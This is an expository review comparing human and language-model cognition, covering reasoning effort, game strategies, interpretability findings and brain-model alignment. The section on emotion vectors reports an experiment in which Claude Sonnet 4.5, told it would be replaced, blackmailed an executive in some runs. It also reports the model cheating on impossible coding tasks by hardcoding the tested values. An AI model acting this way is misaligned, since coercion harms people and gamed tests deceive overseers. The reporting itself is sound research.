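Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on questions that fewer people answered correctly, even after controlling for question category and another model's answers. If they used natural logarithms, human accuracy within a category was about 6 percentage points lower on questions where the model's reasoning was ten times as long. The effect is small, but it shows that a model which avoids most human errors can still spend more effort where people tend to make them, a similarity that comparing accuracy alone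 can miss.

Length may track difficulty without revealing the method. Almost any way of adding takes more steps for ten-digit numbers than for two-digit ones, so two different procedures will both take longer on the longer numbers. A more informative test would use problems that are easier by one method than by another, as response times could distinguish Ana's carrying from Ben's rounding. $4.99 + $2.99 requires two carries but is easy for Ben, who adds 5 and 3 and subtracts two cents. $4.32 + $2.46 requires no carries, but rounding doesn't help much. If a model wrote more for the first sum than for the second, its effort would resemble Ana's rather than Ben's.

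Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to remove some obvious signs of difficulty. Abductive reasoning means finding a plausible explanation for an observation, such as a wet street. Arthur argues that the formal structure of such a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is, so a model can't imitate human effort by responding to that structure. In three models, reasoning effort still rose with human effort, and the models tended to make similar errors. The match improved when the models could explore several lines of reasoning.

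*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied how much reasoning two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models could do and found that this did not change how closely their effort matched people's. One explanation is that the match depends on which problems are harder than others, and allowing more reasoning does not change that order. The study tested only one family of models. It also describes token count as a coarse measure of computation, because a network may do more useful work on one token than on another.

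Several critics have objected that the correlation between the length of a model's written steps and human effort gives little insight into how the models reason. De Varda and colleagues reply that the correlation itself needs explaining, and that it can hold even if the written steps don't describe the process that produced the answer. That defence is reasonable for a claim about the amount of effort. But because the written steps may not describe that process, their length can't establish that the model went through the same steps as a person.

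### The same strategy in one game only

Psychologists also infer strategies from a long series of choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), using two games that reward players for anticipating an opponent. *Mentalization* means working out what someone else believes or intends and acting on it. The researchers collected choices from models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash between August and October 2025.

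In the inspection game, the player is an employee who either works or shirks, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program, although people thought they were playing a person. Players could repeat choices that had been rewarded, or they could track how often the employer inspected. A more advanced player also considers how their own choices affect what the employer expects. The researchers wrote each strategy as a mathematical model and tested which one best predicted people's choices.

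The most advanced strategy fitted both people and GPT-5 best, and their winnings did not differ significantly. Sharing a best-fitting strategy is better evidence of a similar process than similar winnings alone would be. When the researchers simulated players from the fitted models, the simulation for people reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they won. But the simulation for GPT-5 switched on about 43% of rounds, whereas GPT-5 itself switched on 53%.

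That check matters because a strategy can fit better than its competitors and still describe behavior poorly. With ordinary instructions, simple learning from rewards fit GPT-4.1's behavior best, but a simulated player using that strategy worked on 59% of rounds, while GPT-4.1 worked on only 5%.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that thought zero, one or two steps ahead. People did slightly worse as the opponent became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. People's choices best fitted a model in which players continually revise their estimate of the opponent's sophistication. GPT-5's choices best fitted a different model of reasoning about what an opponent will do. Before the penalty for complexity, however, the first model fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as the second, so the difference between people and GPT-5 is smaller than the best-fitting models suggest.

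The conditions also differed. GPT-5 received a list of the previous ten rounds, with letters in place of rock, paper and scissors, while people had no list and only three seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both the same history would have made the comparison stronger. A person with the list and more time might have played more like GPT-5. Under the conditions tested, the apparent match in strategy in one game doesn't carry over to the other.

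### Across 258 experiments

A striking similarity between human and machine answers in one experiment may not be typical. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about common sense, including judgments about physical events, other people's goals, and who deserves blame. The researchers put each experiment into a standard format so that people and models received closely matched instructions and options. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

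They measured similarity by the squared correlation, $R^2$, between the average human and model answers in each experiment. For comparison, they estimated how well average human answers agreed with those of other people.

| Material | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The best models therefore captured much of the variation in human judgments but remained far from matching people. Larger and newer models did better, although among open models release date made little consistent difference after the researchers controlled for size. Progress was also much slower than on tests of mathematics and programming.

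Unreliable human data explains only part of the gap. The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recognising the studies didn't seem to help Gemini much. It could name the source paper from the materials about 17% of the time, but its answers were not significantly closer to people's when its guess was closer to the right title.

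Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average $R^2$ of 0.24 for videos. Its fit could range from nearly perfect to close to zero across experiments on the same topic, and it sometimes differed widely within a single paper. A match on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will match people on a related one.

Wu and colleagues argue that better performance doesn't explain why the models differed from people. Only 11 of the experiments had reported accuracy figures, and in these people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's answers were closer to people's in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. This and the finding that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less than weaker models did can both be true. As a model that is worse than people improves, it becomes more like them because it stops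 making mistakes that they don't make. Once it is better than people, further improvement makes it less like them, because it also stops making mistakes that they do make.

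## Measurements inside language models

Researchers who have a language model's weights can look inside it for the steps behind its answers. They can record the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

The numbers in each token's list at each layer are the network's *activations*. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns across many activations that appear when the text involves something specific, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.

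### Information that is present and information that is used

The simplest measurement is to train a small program, called a *probe*, to read a piece of information from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A cash register stores the date and prints it on receipts, but a wrong date wouldn't change the total.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, recorded the activations that seven language models produced at the full stop ending a sentence. The models ranged from GPT-2 XL (2019) to GPT-OSS-20b (2025). They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the whole sentence from those activations alone. It made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". The activations therefore contain the sentence, but this doesn't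 show that the language models ever use that information, because the separate network did the reconstruction.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature while the network is running. If $h$ is the list of activations at some position and $v$ is the feature's pattern, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The network then computes everything after that point as usual. The test is most convincing when the researchers predict a specific new answer, because general damage could spoil an answer in many ways but would rarely produce that one.

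Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024 that newer models have since surpassed. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

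The researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network, with 30 million possible features, to imitate parts of the language model in a more readable form, and drew a diagram of which features strengthened which others. The diagram contained both a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct route.

A diagram of the imitation might be wrong about Claude, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. Weakening the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded from the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A network that had only linked Dallas with Austin probably would not have given that answer, so Claude was using the Texas step.

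The same method provides evidence about whether text generation is a random walk. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting features for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Claude still sampled one token at a time, but the probabilities for the early tokens depended on the word planned for the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

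### Adding 36 and 59

Ana would get 95 by carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it computes the answer along two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Each path makes some answers more likely, and 95 is the answer that fits both.

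Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out the right one. For example, if the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the closest candidate is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This procedure doesn't require carrying.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no written sum. One was a reference list citing volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted 1995 as the publication year, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature is therefore a step Claude can reuse, not part of a memorized answer to 36 + 59. When asked how it had got 95, however, Claude described carrying the 1.

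Human mental arithmetic also involves both recall and estimation. Most adults know the single-digit sums by heart, much as Claude has a stored result for 6 and 9, and have a sense of roughly how large an answer should be. In 1978 Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia found that people reject a wrong sum faster when it is far from the right one. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who could tell that 2 + 2 = 9 was wrong but not that 2 + 2 = 5 was.

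These findings show that people have both abilities, but not that they combine them as Claude does. In Ana's method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones. Ben would add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. His rounding resembles Claude's estimate, but he knows exactly how much he rounded and corrects for it, while Claude uses its last-digit path to get the exact answer. All three recall small sums and combine partial results, but their individual steps differ.

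Because the model uses two paths, it and a person could both be off by ten for unrelated reasons. If Ana forgets to carry the 1, she gets 85. If Claude's estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would also be 85. Sums such as 34 + 52 would help to distinguish these two causes, because they require no carrying but a bad estimate could still produce an error of ten.

### Looking back through the text

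Psychologists often study event memory by showing people a list of words and asking them to recall the words in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall a word that was near it on the list, and more often the word after it than the word before it. Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana explained such patterns in 2009 with the context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. It assumes that each word becomes linked to a mental context that changes gradually:

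$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + \beta\, c_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the context when word $i$ appears, $c_i^{\text{in}}$ is what that word brings to mind, $\rho$ controls how much of the old context remains, and $\beta$ controls how much is new. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and successive words bring unrelated things to mind, the contexts of neighbouring words have a similarity of 0.8. The similarity falls to 0.64 for words two places apart and 0.51 for words three places apart.

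Recalling a word restores its context, which then prompts recall of words with similar contexts. Recall tends to move forward because each word affects the contexts that come after it but not those that came before.

Language models, too, have a mechanism that moves from one item to its successor. If "Mercer Street" appears in a text and "Mercer" appears again later, attention heads called *induction heads* find the earlier "Mercer" and make the token that followed it, "Street", more likely to come next. These heads contribute to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

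Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that induction heads resemble the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human episodic memory in behaviour, function and mechanism. In language models trained on large amounts of text, heads that resembled CMR often appeared in the middle and late layers and had biases similar to those of human memory. Results from disabling these heads suggested that the models use them for in-context learning.

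This goes further than comparing what people and models recall, because it includes a mechanism and a causal test. But only the models were tested this way. The human side of the comparison is a theory, CMR, which psychologists support mainly with the order and timing of people's recall. As John Anderson argued about mental images, a different representation paired with a different process could predict the same behaviour. The resemblance is therefore evidence of a shared procedure only to the extent that CMR describes the human one correctly.

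An induction head has no equivalent of a continuing personal past. When Carla, the coffee drinker, recalls that a health site withdrew a story last spring, her memory is part of a life that includes what she did before and has done since. An induction head searches only the current input, which is gone once the conversation ends, and the conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software can save notes and add them to a later conversation, but the model processes them as text, and an induction head would treat a note about its own earlier conversation much like a note about someone else's.

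### Emotion concepts and preferences

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc hold that a model's layers compute without wanting anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) represents emotions internally and whether these representations affect its behaviour.

They started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers then calculated a vector for each emotion $e$:

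$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about the emotion $e$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting $\bar{h}$ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one message, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

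The vectors are also arranged somewhat like human emotions. Their main dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and another correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. The researchers don't find this surprising, because a simple analysis of the words might produce a similar arrangement. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared process, as is models' ability to reproduce the circle of colours from text.

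Experiments that added the vectors to the model's activations are more informative. The researchers had the model choose between the activities in each of many pairs, then used its choices to calculate a chess-style Elo rating for each of 64 activities. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated the "hostile" vector low ones. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector added and 15% of the time with the "hostile" one.

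Sofroniew and colleagues also used a test in which the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognized that it was being tested. They changed the activations by 5% of their typical size.

| Change to the activations | Runs with blackmail |
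|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Strengthen "desperate" | 72% |
| Weaken "desperate" | 0% |
| Strengthen "calm" | 0% |
| Weaken "calm" | 66% |

General damage to the model doesn't explain these results well, because opposite changes had opposite effects. A simple contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions doesn't explain them well either, because strengthening "happy" and strengthening "sad" both reduced blackmail.

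In another experiment, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the particular numbers used to test it. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Yet the text it produced with the vector increased showed no clear signs of desperation, so someone who had only the text would have missed the cause of the change.

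Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions". They don't infer that the model feels anything, and say the mechanism may be very different from human emotion. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The researchers found no lasting emotional state specific to the assistant.

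Researchers looked for a lasting emotional state in a language model by training a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that the probe couldn't detect. The model can also use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier in the text, so it could track the emotion without keeping it active.

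These results count strongly against the claim that nothing inside a model resembles a preference, because Sonnet 4.5 has internal states that respond to a situation and push its choices in a predictable direction. The results don't show that the model wants anything. A novelist can work out what a desperate character would do without being desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about a character called Claude. They argue that the representations still matter because the character's actions are the system's actions.

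Carla's alarm at the coffee headline also changes her choices, so the model's states share one function with human alarm. But her alarm can make her heart beat faster, last after she puts down her phone, and concern something that could happen to her. The experiments provide no evidence that the model's states have any of these properties.

### Keeping track of who did what

"The site corrected the newspaper" and "The newspaper corrected the site" contain the same words, but they should make a reader distrust different outlets. To combine information properly, a system has to represent the role each thing plays. Symbolic theories of thought explain this by putting separate symbols into positions such as subject and object. A neural network has only lists of numbers, and adding the words' lists would give the same total for both sentences.

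Yale linguist McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn to approximate symbols in positions. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy draws a comparison with a pointillist painting, which looks like unrelated dots up close but shows a pattern from further away.

The researchers used a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, developed in the late 1980s. Each item has a list of numbers $f_i$, and each role has a list $r_i$. The formula multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a small table for each pair, and adds the tables:

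$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

$W$ and $b$ convert the total into a list of the same length as the network's own. To see how this preserves roles, let "site" be $(2, 1)$, "newspaper" $(1, 3)$, subject $(1, 0)$ and object $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

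The left column gives the subject and the right column the object. Simply adding the two words would have given $(3, 4)$ both times.

The main test used GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, including turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers fitted the formula to the model's activations, then replaced the activations for the varying parts of each problem with the formula's values, at every layer. This should have caused mistakes if the model relied on information that the formula left out. When the formula used roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

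They also edited one part of a sentence at a time. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's values for "polite" as a description of the object and added its values for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In arithmetic, an edit that replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time.

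The model might still have learned each pairing separately, with one pattern for "polite" describing a subject and an unrelated one for "polite" describing an object. To check, the researchers fitted the formula without certain pairings and then tested it on those pairings. If the pairings were unrelated, the formula could do no better with $n$ of them missing than match the leftover words to the leftover positions at random, which succeeds with probability $1/n!$, or one in six for three missing pairings. When several pairings were missing, the formula did much better than this on every task except arithmetic.

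GPT-OSS used information about the words' roles in these tasks, which is evidence against the view that models only associate words with one another. But the tasks were short and had regular structures, so the results don't show how well GPT-OSS tracks roles in a long news story. A model that tracks roles can also still be sensitive to subject matter, as the content-sensitive attention heads in other models show.

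McCoy and colleagues think that networks are only approximately symbolic, partly because 10% of the edits failed. They found another sign of this when they used a second network to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer activations at full stops. The second network got 71% of sentences completely right from these activations and 96% from the formula's values, although it had trained only on the model's activations. The formula seems to be a cleaner version of a structure that the model represents with some noise.

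People can combine ideas in new ways, which has long been an argument that human thought uses symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, McCoy and colleagues say that neural networks weaken this argument because they show similar abilities. If networks learn approximate symbols to do this, people might too, but McCoy and colleagues say that strong claims about the brain would require evidence from brain recordings.

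### How far the findings reach

A mechanism found in one model may be absent from another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as a biased sample that shows only that certain mechanisms exist. Shah and colleagues argue that a match with people in a single model proves at most that a match is possible. They recommend comparing models that differ in design or training to learn which differences matter.

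Even small networks can represent the same input differently. McCoy and colleagues trained some to copy lists of letters and others to reverse them. The copying networks mostly tracked each letter's position from the start of the list, while the reversing networks mostly tracked it from the end. A newer version of Claude could therefore use different steps to add 36 and 59 than Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

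More than one explanation can also fit the same activations. A formula that records positions from both ends of a list will fit a network that counts only from the start, because the extra information can go unused. Smolensky's formula is general enough to include the main alternative schemes for combining items and roles, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

Interventions rule out some explanations but have limits. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert the synonym features at six times their normal strength. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they control it at normal strength. The researchers also took as given which earlier tokens the attention heads drew on, so their diagrams didn't explain how the network selected that information.

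The largest gap in the evidence is on the human side. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford University, points out that all of a language model's pieces and their interactions are visible, so the remaining problem is to explain them in terms people can understand. Researchers can disturb parts of a living brain, but not nearly precisely enough to replace a person's thought of Texas with a thought of California and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". To compare how Ana and Claude add, they would have to compare a mechanism they had tested directly in Claude with one they had inferred largely from Ana's response times, her mistakes and her own account of what she did.

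## Comparisons between models and brain recordings

Brain recordings can provide some of the missing evidence about people. Researchers present the same pictures or story to a brain and a network, record the activity in both, and measure how well one set of recordings predicts the other. Electrodes can record from single cells or small groups of cells, but they require surgery, so most such recordings come from monkeys or from people being treated for epilepsy. Functional MRI (fMRI) is safe for volunteers, but it measures slow changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of cells.

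### Fitting a map from a model to a brain

*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) uses a typical version of the method. Its recordings cover 3,200 images and come from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a region that helps to recognise objects. Averaging the responses over 50 presentations of each image removes much of the random variation.

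The researchers put the same images into a network and record the activations in one of its layers. For each site in the brain, a program then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that comes close to the site's responses:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted response and $\beta_j$ is the weight on unit $j$. A layer often has more units than there are images, so with unrestricted weights the program could fit almost any set of responses. It therefore minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression.

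A good fit to images the program has already used proves little, so the researchers divide the images into five groups, fit the weights on four and predict the responses to the fifth. They repeat this until every group has been the test group.

Even a perfect model couldn't predict random variation in the recordings. To allow for this, researchers split the repeated presentations into two halves and check how well the halves agree. If $r$ is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, and $\rho_p$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the predictions and the brain responses, the share of repeatable variation that the model explains is

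$$\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_p\,\rho_b}}\right)^2$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.6, $\rho_b$ is 0.81 and the predictions are perfectly reliable. The corrected correlation is $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$, so the model explains about 44% of the repeatable variation and 36% of the total variation.

The method works only if the test items are really new. Brain measurements taken a moment apart resemble each other, so if the test moments of a story fall between the training moments, a map can score well without capturing anything about language. A well-known 2021 study reported that language models predicted nearly all of the predictable brain activity in response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis of that study's datasets, described in *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026), attributed much of the match to how the original researchers had split the data and to simple properties such as this resemblance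 over time.

### Why the map can work without a shared process

Suppose one brain cell responds to an object's height and another to its width, while one unit in a network responds to height plus width and another to height minus width. Half the sum of the two units' responses is the height, and half their difference is the width. A linear map from the units to the cells therefore predicts both cells perfectly, although no unit in the network responds to height alone.

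The map shows that the network has the information, but not how the network got it. Both systems receive the same picture, so if they preserve the same facts about it, one's activity will predict the other's, even if their procedures differ. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared nine vision networks with human IT cortex. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers, so they can't all go through the same sequence of steps as the brain, but after training and fitting they all predicted the brain's responses well.

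In 2025, Adrien Doerig and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that language models can predict how the human brain responds to visual scenes (Freie Universität Berlin, 2025). The models received only written descriptions of the scenes. Text contains a lot of information about what people see, as it does about how they rate colours. Another group then used language models to predict visual responses in macaques and found a markedly similar pattern. Macaques have no language, so the match doesn't require a brain that processes images in a language-like way.

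In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) replies to neuroscientists who suggest that language models and brains may share computational principles. Murphy concludes that a match between a model's activations and a brain's can constrain theories about mechanisms but can't by itself identify a mechanism. Inferring a shared mechanism from good predictions alone would be affirming the consequent.

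*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why the match is so common. It compared 162 vision models and found that those sharing more features with other models also predicted activity in macaque IT cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74. The shared features appeared in networks with different designs, training goals and training images, so they may reflect the visual world itself. A brain and a network could both learn to separate animals from furniture because the difference is useful and easy to see. Their representations would then be similar, but they could still have learned and computed them differently.

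### Prediction and order in language

In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues made one of the strongest cases for similarity. Nine people with electrodes in their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers compared the recordings with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The listeners' brain activity contained information about a word several hundred milliseconds before they heard it. Activity also rose after words to which GPT-2 had given a low probability. GPT-2's activations for a word, which depend on the preceding text, predicted brain responses better than a fixed list of numbers for each word did.

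The researchers concluded that people, like the model, continually predict the next word, compare the prediction with what they hear, and represent words in context. But the early activity may not reflect prediction, because neighbouring words are related. Activity just before "York" may be a response to "New", and a map could identify "York" from it even if the listener predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues still found early information after trying to remove the overlap between adjacent words, but words further apart can also be related. The response to unlikely words is better evidence that people predict, though it doesn't show that they calculate their predictions as GPT-2 does.

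A later study by Goldstein and colleagues, which drew wide attention in January 2026, compared the order of a model's layers with the timing of brain activity. The researchers found when each layer of GPT-2 XL and the 2023 model Llama 2 best predicted brain activity around each word of a story. In Broca's area and other language regions, deeper layers matched later activity. Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026) describes the brain and the model as climbing "much the same ladder", from raw sound up to meaning.

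The models received a transcript, so they have no counterpart to the earliest stages of listening, in which a person turns sound into words. For the later stages, the shared order is stronger evidence of similarity than an overall match, because a brain that worked out meaning in a very different order would probably not have produced it. But the order is a coarse description, since any system that gradually combines a word with its context will have less context early on and more later. The result also doesn't imply that the brain has 48 steps corresponding to the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.

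Many studies of vision had matched the early layers of neural networks to early visual areas and the deep layers to later ones. Sexton and Love argued that these matches involve variation that the brain and the model share but that isn't relevant to the task. They replaced a network's activations with translated brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise the object. By this test, all the visual areas they examined corresponded best to later layers. The language result might not change in the same way, but the example shows that an order found by correlation may not hold when tested by function.

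*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) compared three speech models with recordings from inside the brains of people listening to a podcast. Simple features of speech, such as its acoustics, individual speech sounds and grammar, explained most of the match between the models and the recordings. The models also captured some information about meaning that these features couldn't explain, and captured more of it when they were larger or received more context.

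Some of the shared information about meaning isn't specific to one language. *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2026) used multilingual models and brain scans of speakers of 21 languages. Maps fitted on some languages also predicted responses to others without further fitting. A map that relied on the sounds or vocabulary of particular languages should have failed this test. Both people and models therefore seem to represent content in a form that carries over between languages, although they could extract it from a sentence in different ways.

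The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* reports that language models tuned on brain recordings follow the brain's processing hierarchy more closely than ordinary models do. This closer match is weaker evidence of similar processes than one that arises without training on brain data. Centaur's match to human choices has the same limitation, since Centaur was trained on human choices.

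### From the brain back to the model

All these studies predict brain activity from model activity. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also predicts model activity from brain activity. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

The images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, faces and planes, against various backgrounds. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 1,320 of these images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other artistic versions. An earlier presentation of the project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

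The best models explained about half of the variation in the monkeys' responses. But the researchers couldn't predict the responses of many of these models' units from the monkeys' cells. Predicting one monkey's cells from the other's gave similar results in both directions.

A network can predict a brain area better than the area predicts the network. Suppose the network has equal numbers of units for shape, colour, surface texture and background, which vary independently, while the brain area has cells only for shape and colour. The network predicts every cell in the area perfectly, but the area predicts only half of the network's units. Someone who measured only how well the network predicts the area could conclude that the two were identical.

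A one-way score can't establish that two processes match, because a match has to hold in both directions. The extra units may also contribute much to the network's answers. In this example, the network might recognise a zebra mainly from its texture, while the monkey recognises it mainly from its shape.

Part of the asymmetry could come from incomplete recordings. Researchers can read every unit in a network, but electrodes reach only a tiny sample of an animal's cells, so a feature that seems to be missing from the brain may be in cells that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys doesn't fully answer this objection, because it compares two small samples, which can predict each other equally badly. The asymmetry is most convincing when researchers also limit the network to a small random sample of its units.

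Muzellec and Kar have other evidence that the distinction is real. They compared the 10% of a model's units that the monkeys' cells predicted best with the 10% they predicted worst. In four kinds of network, the best-predicted units were better at predicting which objects macaques and 80 human participants found hard to tell apart. So the networks seem to have some features that resemble those of the primate visual system and are relevant to primate behaviour, and others that primates may not use.

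Kar also took part in a study that favours similarity. York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain, research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers trained monkeys and a network with a brain-like design to identify the same objects. As the network improved, its activations changed in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the monkeys' brains. Parallel changes are less likely to arise by chance than a single match. But learning the same distinctions could lead two systems to the same result even if they adjusted their connections by different rules.

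In August 2026 Kostousov and colleagues tested whether training could reduce the asymmetry. They used a single kind of vision network that learns without labels, and changed how its activations varied across images. Statisticians can sort this variation into independent directions, from the largest to the smallest. In many networks the share $\lambda_i$ of the variation along direction $i$ falls roughly as

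$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variation as the first. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, it has only about 3% as much, so the network effectively uses fewer directions. The researchers added a penalty during training that pushed $\alpha$ towards a chosen value. They did not train on any brain data.

In the group with the highest $\alpha$, monkey cells explained 29% of the variation in the network's units, compared with 12% for the ordinary network. To combine the two directions, the researchers used a score that is low if either one is low:

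$$\frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{fwd}}$ is how much of the brain's activity the network explains, and $R_{\text{rev}}$ is how much of the network's activity the brain explains. The score rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but working backwards from these figures suggests that forward prediction fell from around half or more to about a third.

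The improvement may have occurred because a network with fewer directions of variation has fewer features that the brain lacks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the network became more like a brain. In the example of shape and colour, deleting the units for texture and background would raise reverse prediction from 50% to 100% without changing how the network detects shapes. The experiment does show that the asymmetry isn't a fixed property of artificial networks.

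### Sentences with the same words

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Most brain studies of language use ordinary stories, in which sentences with different meanings also have different words. A model could match the brain recordings from such a study well just by tracking which words appear.

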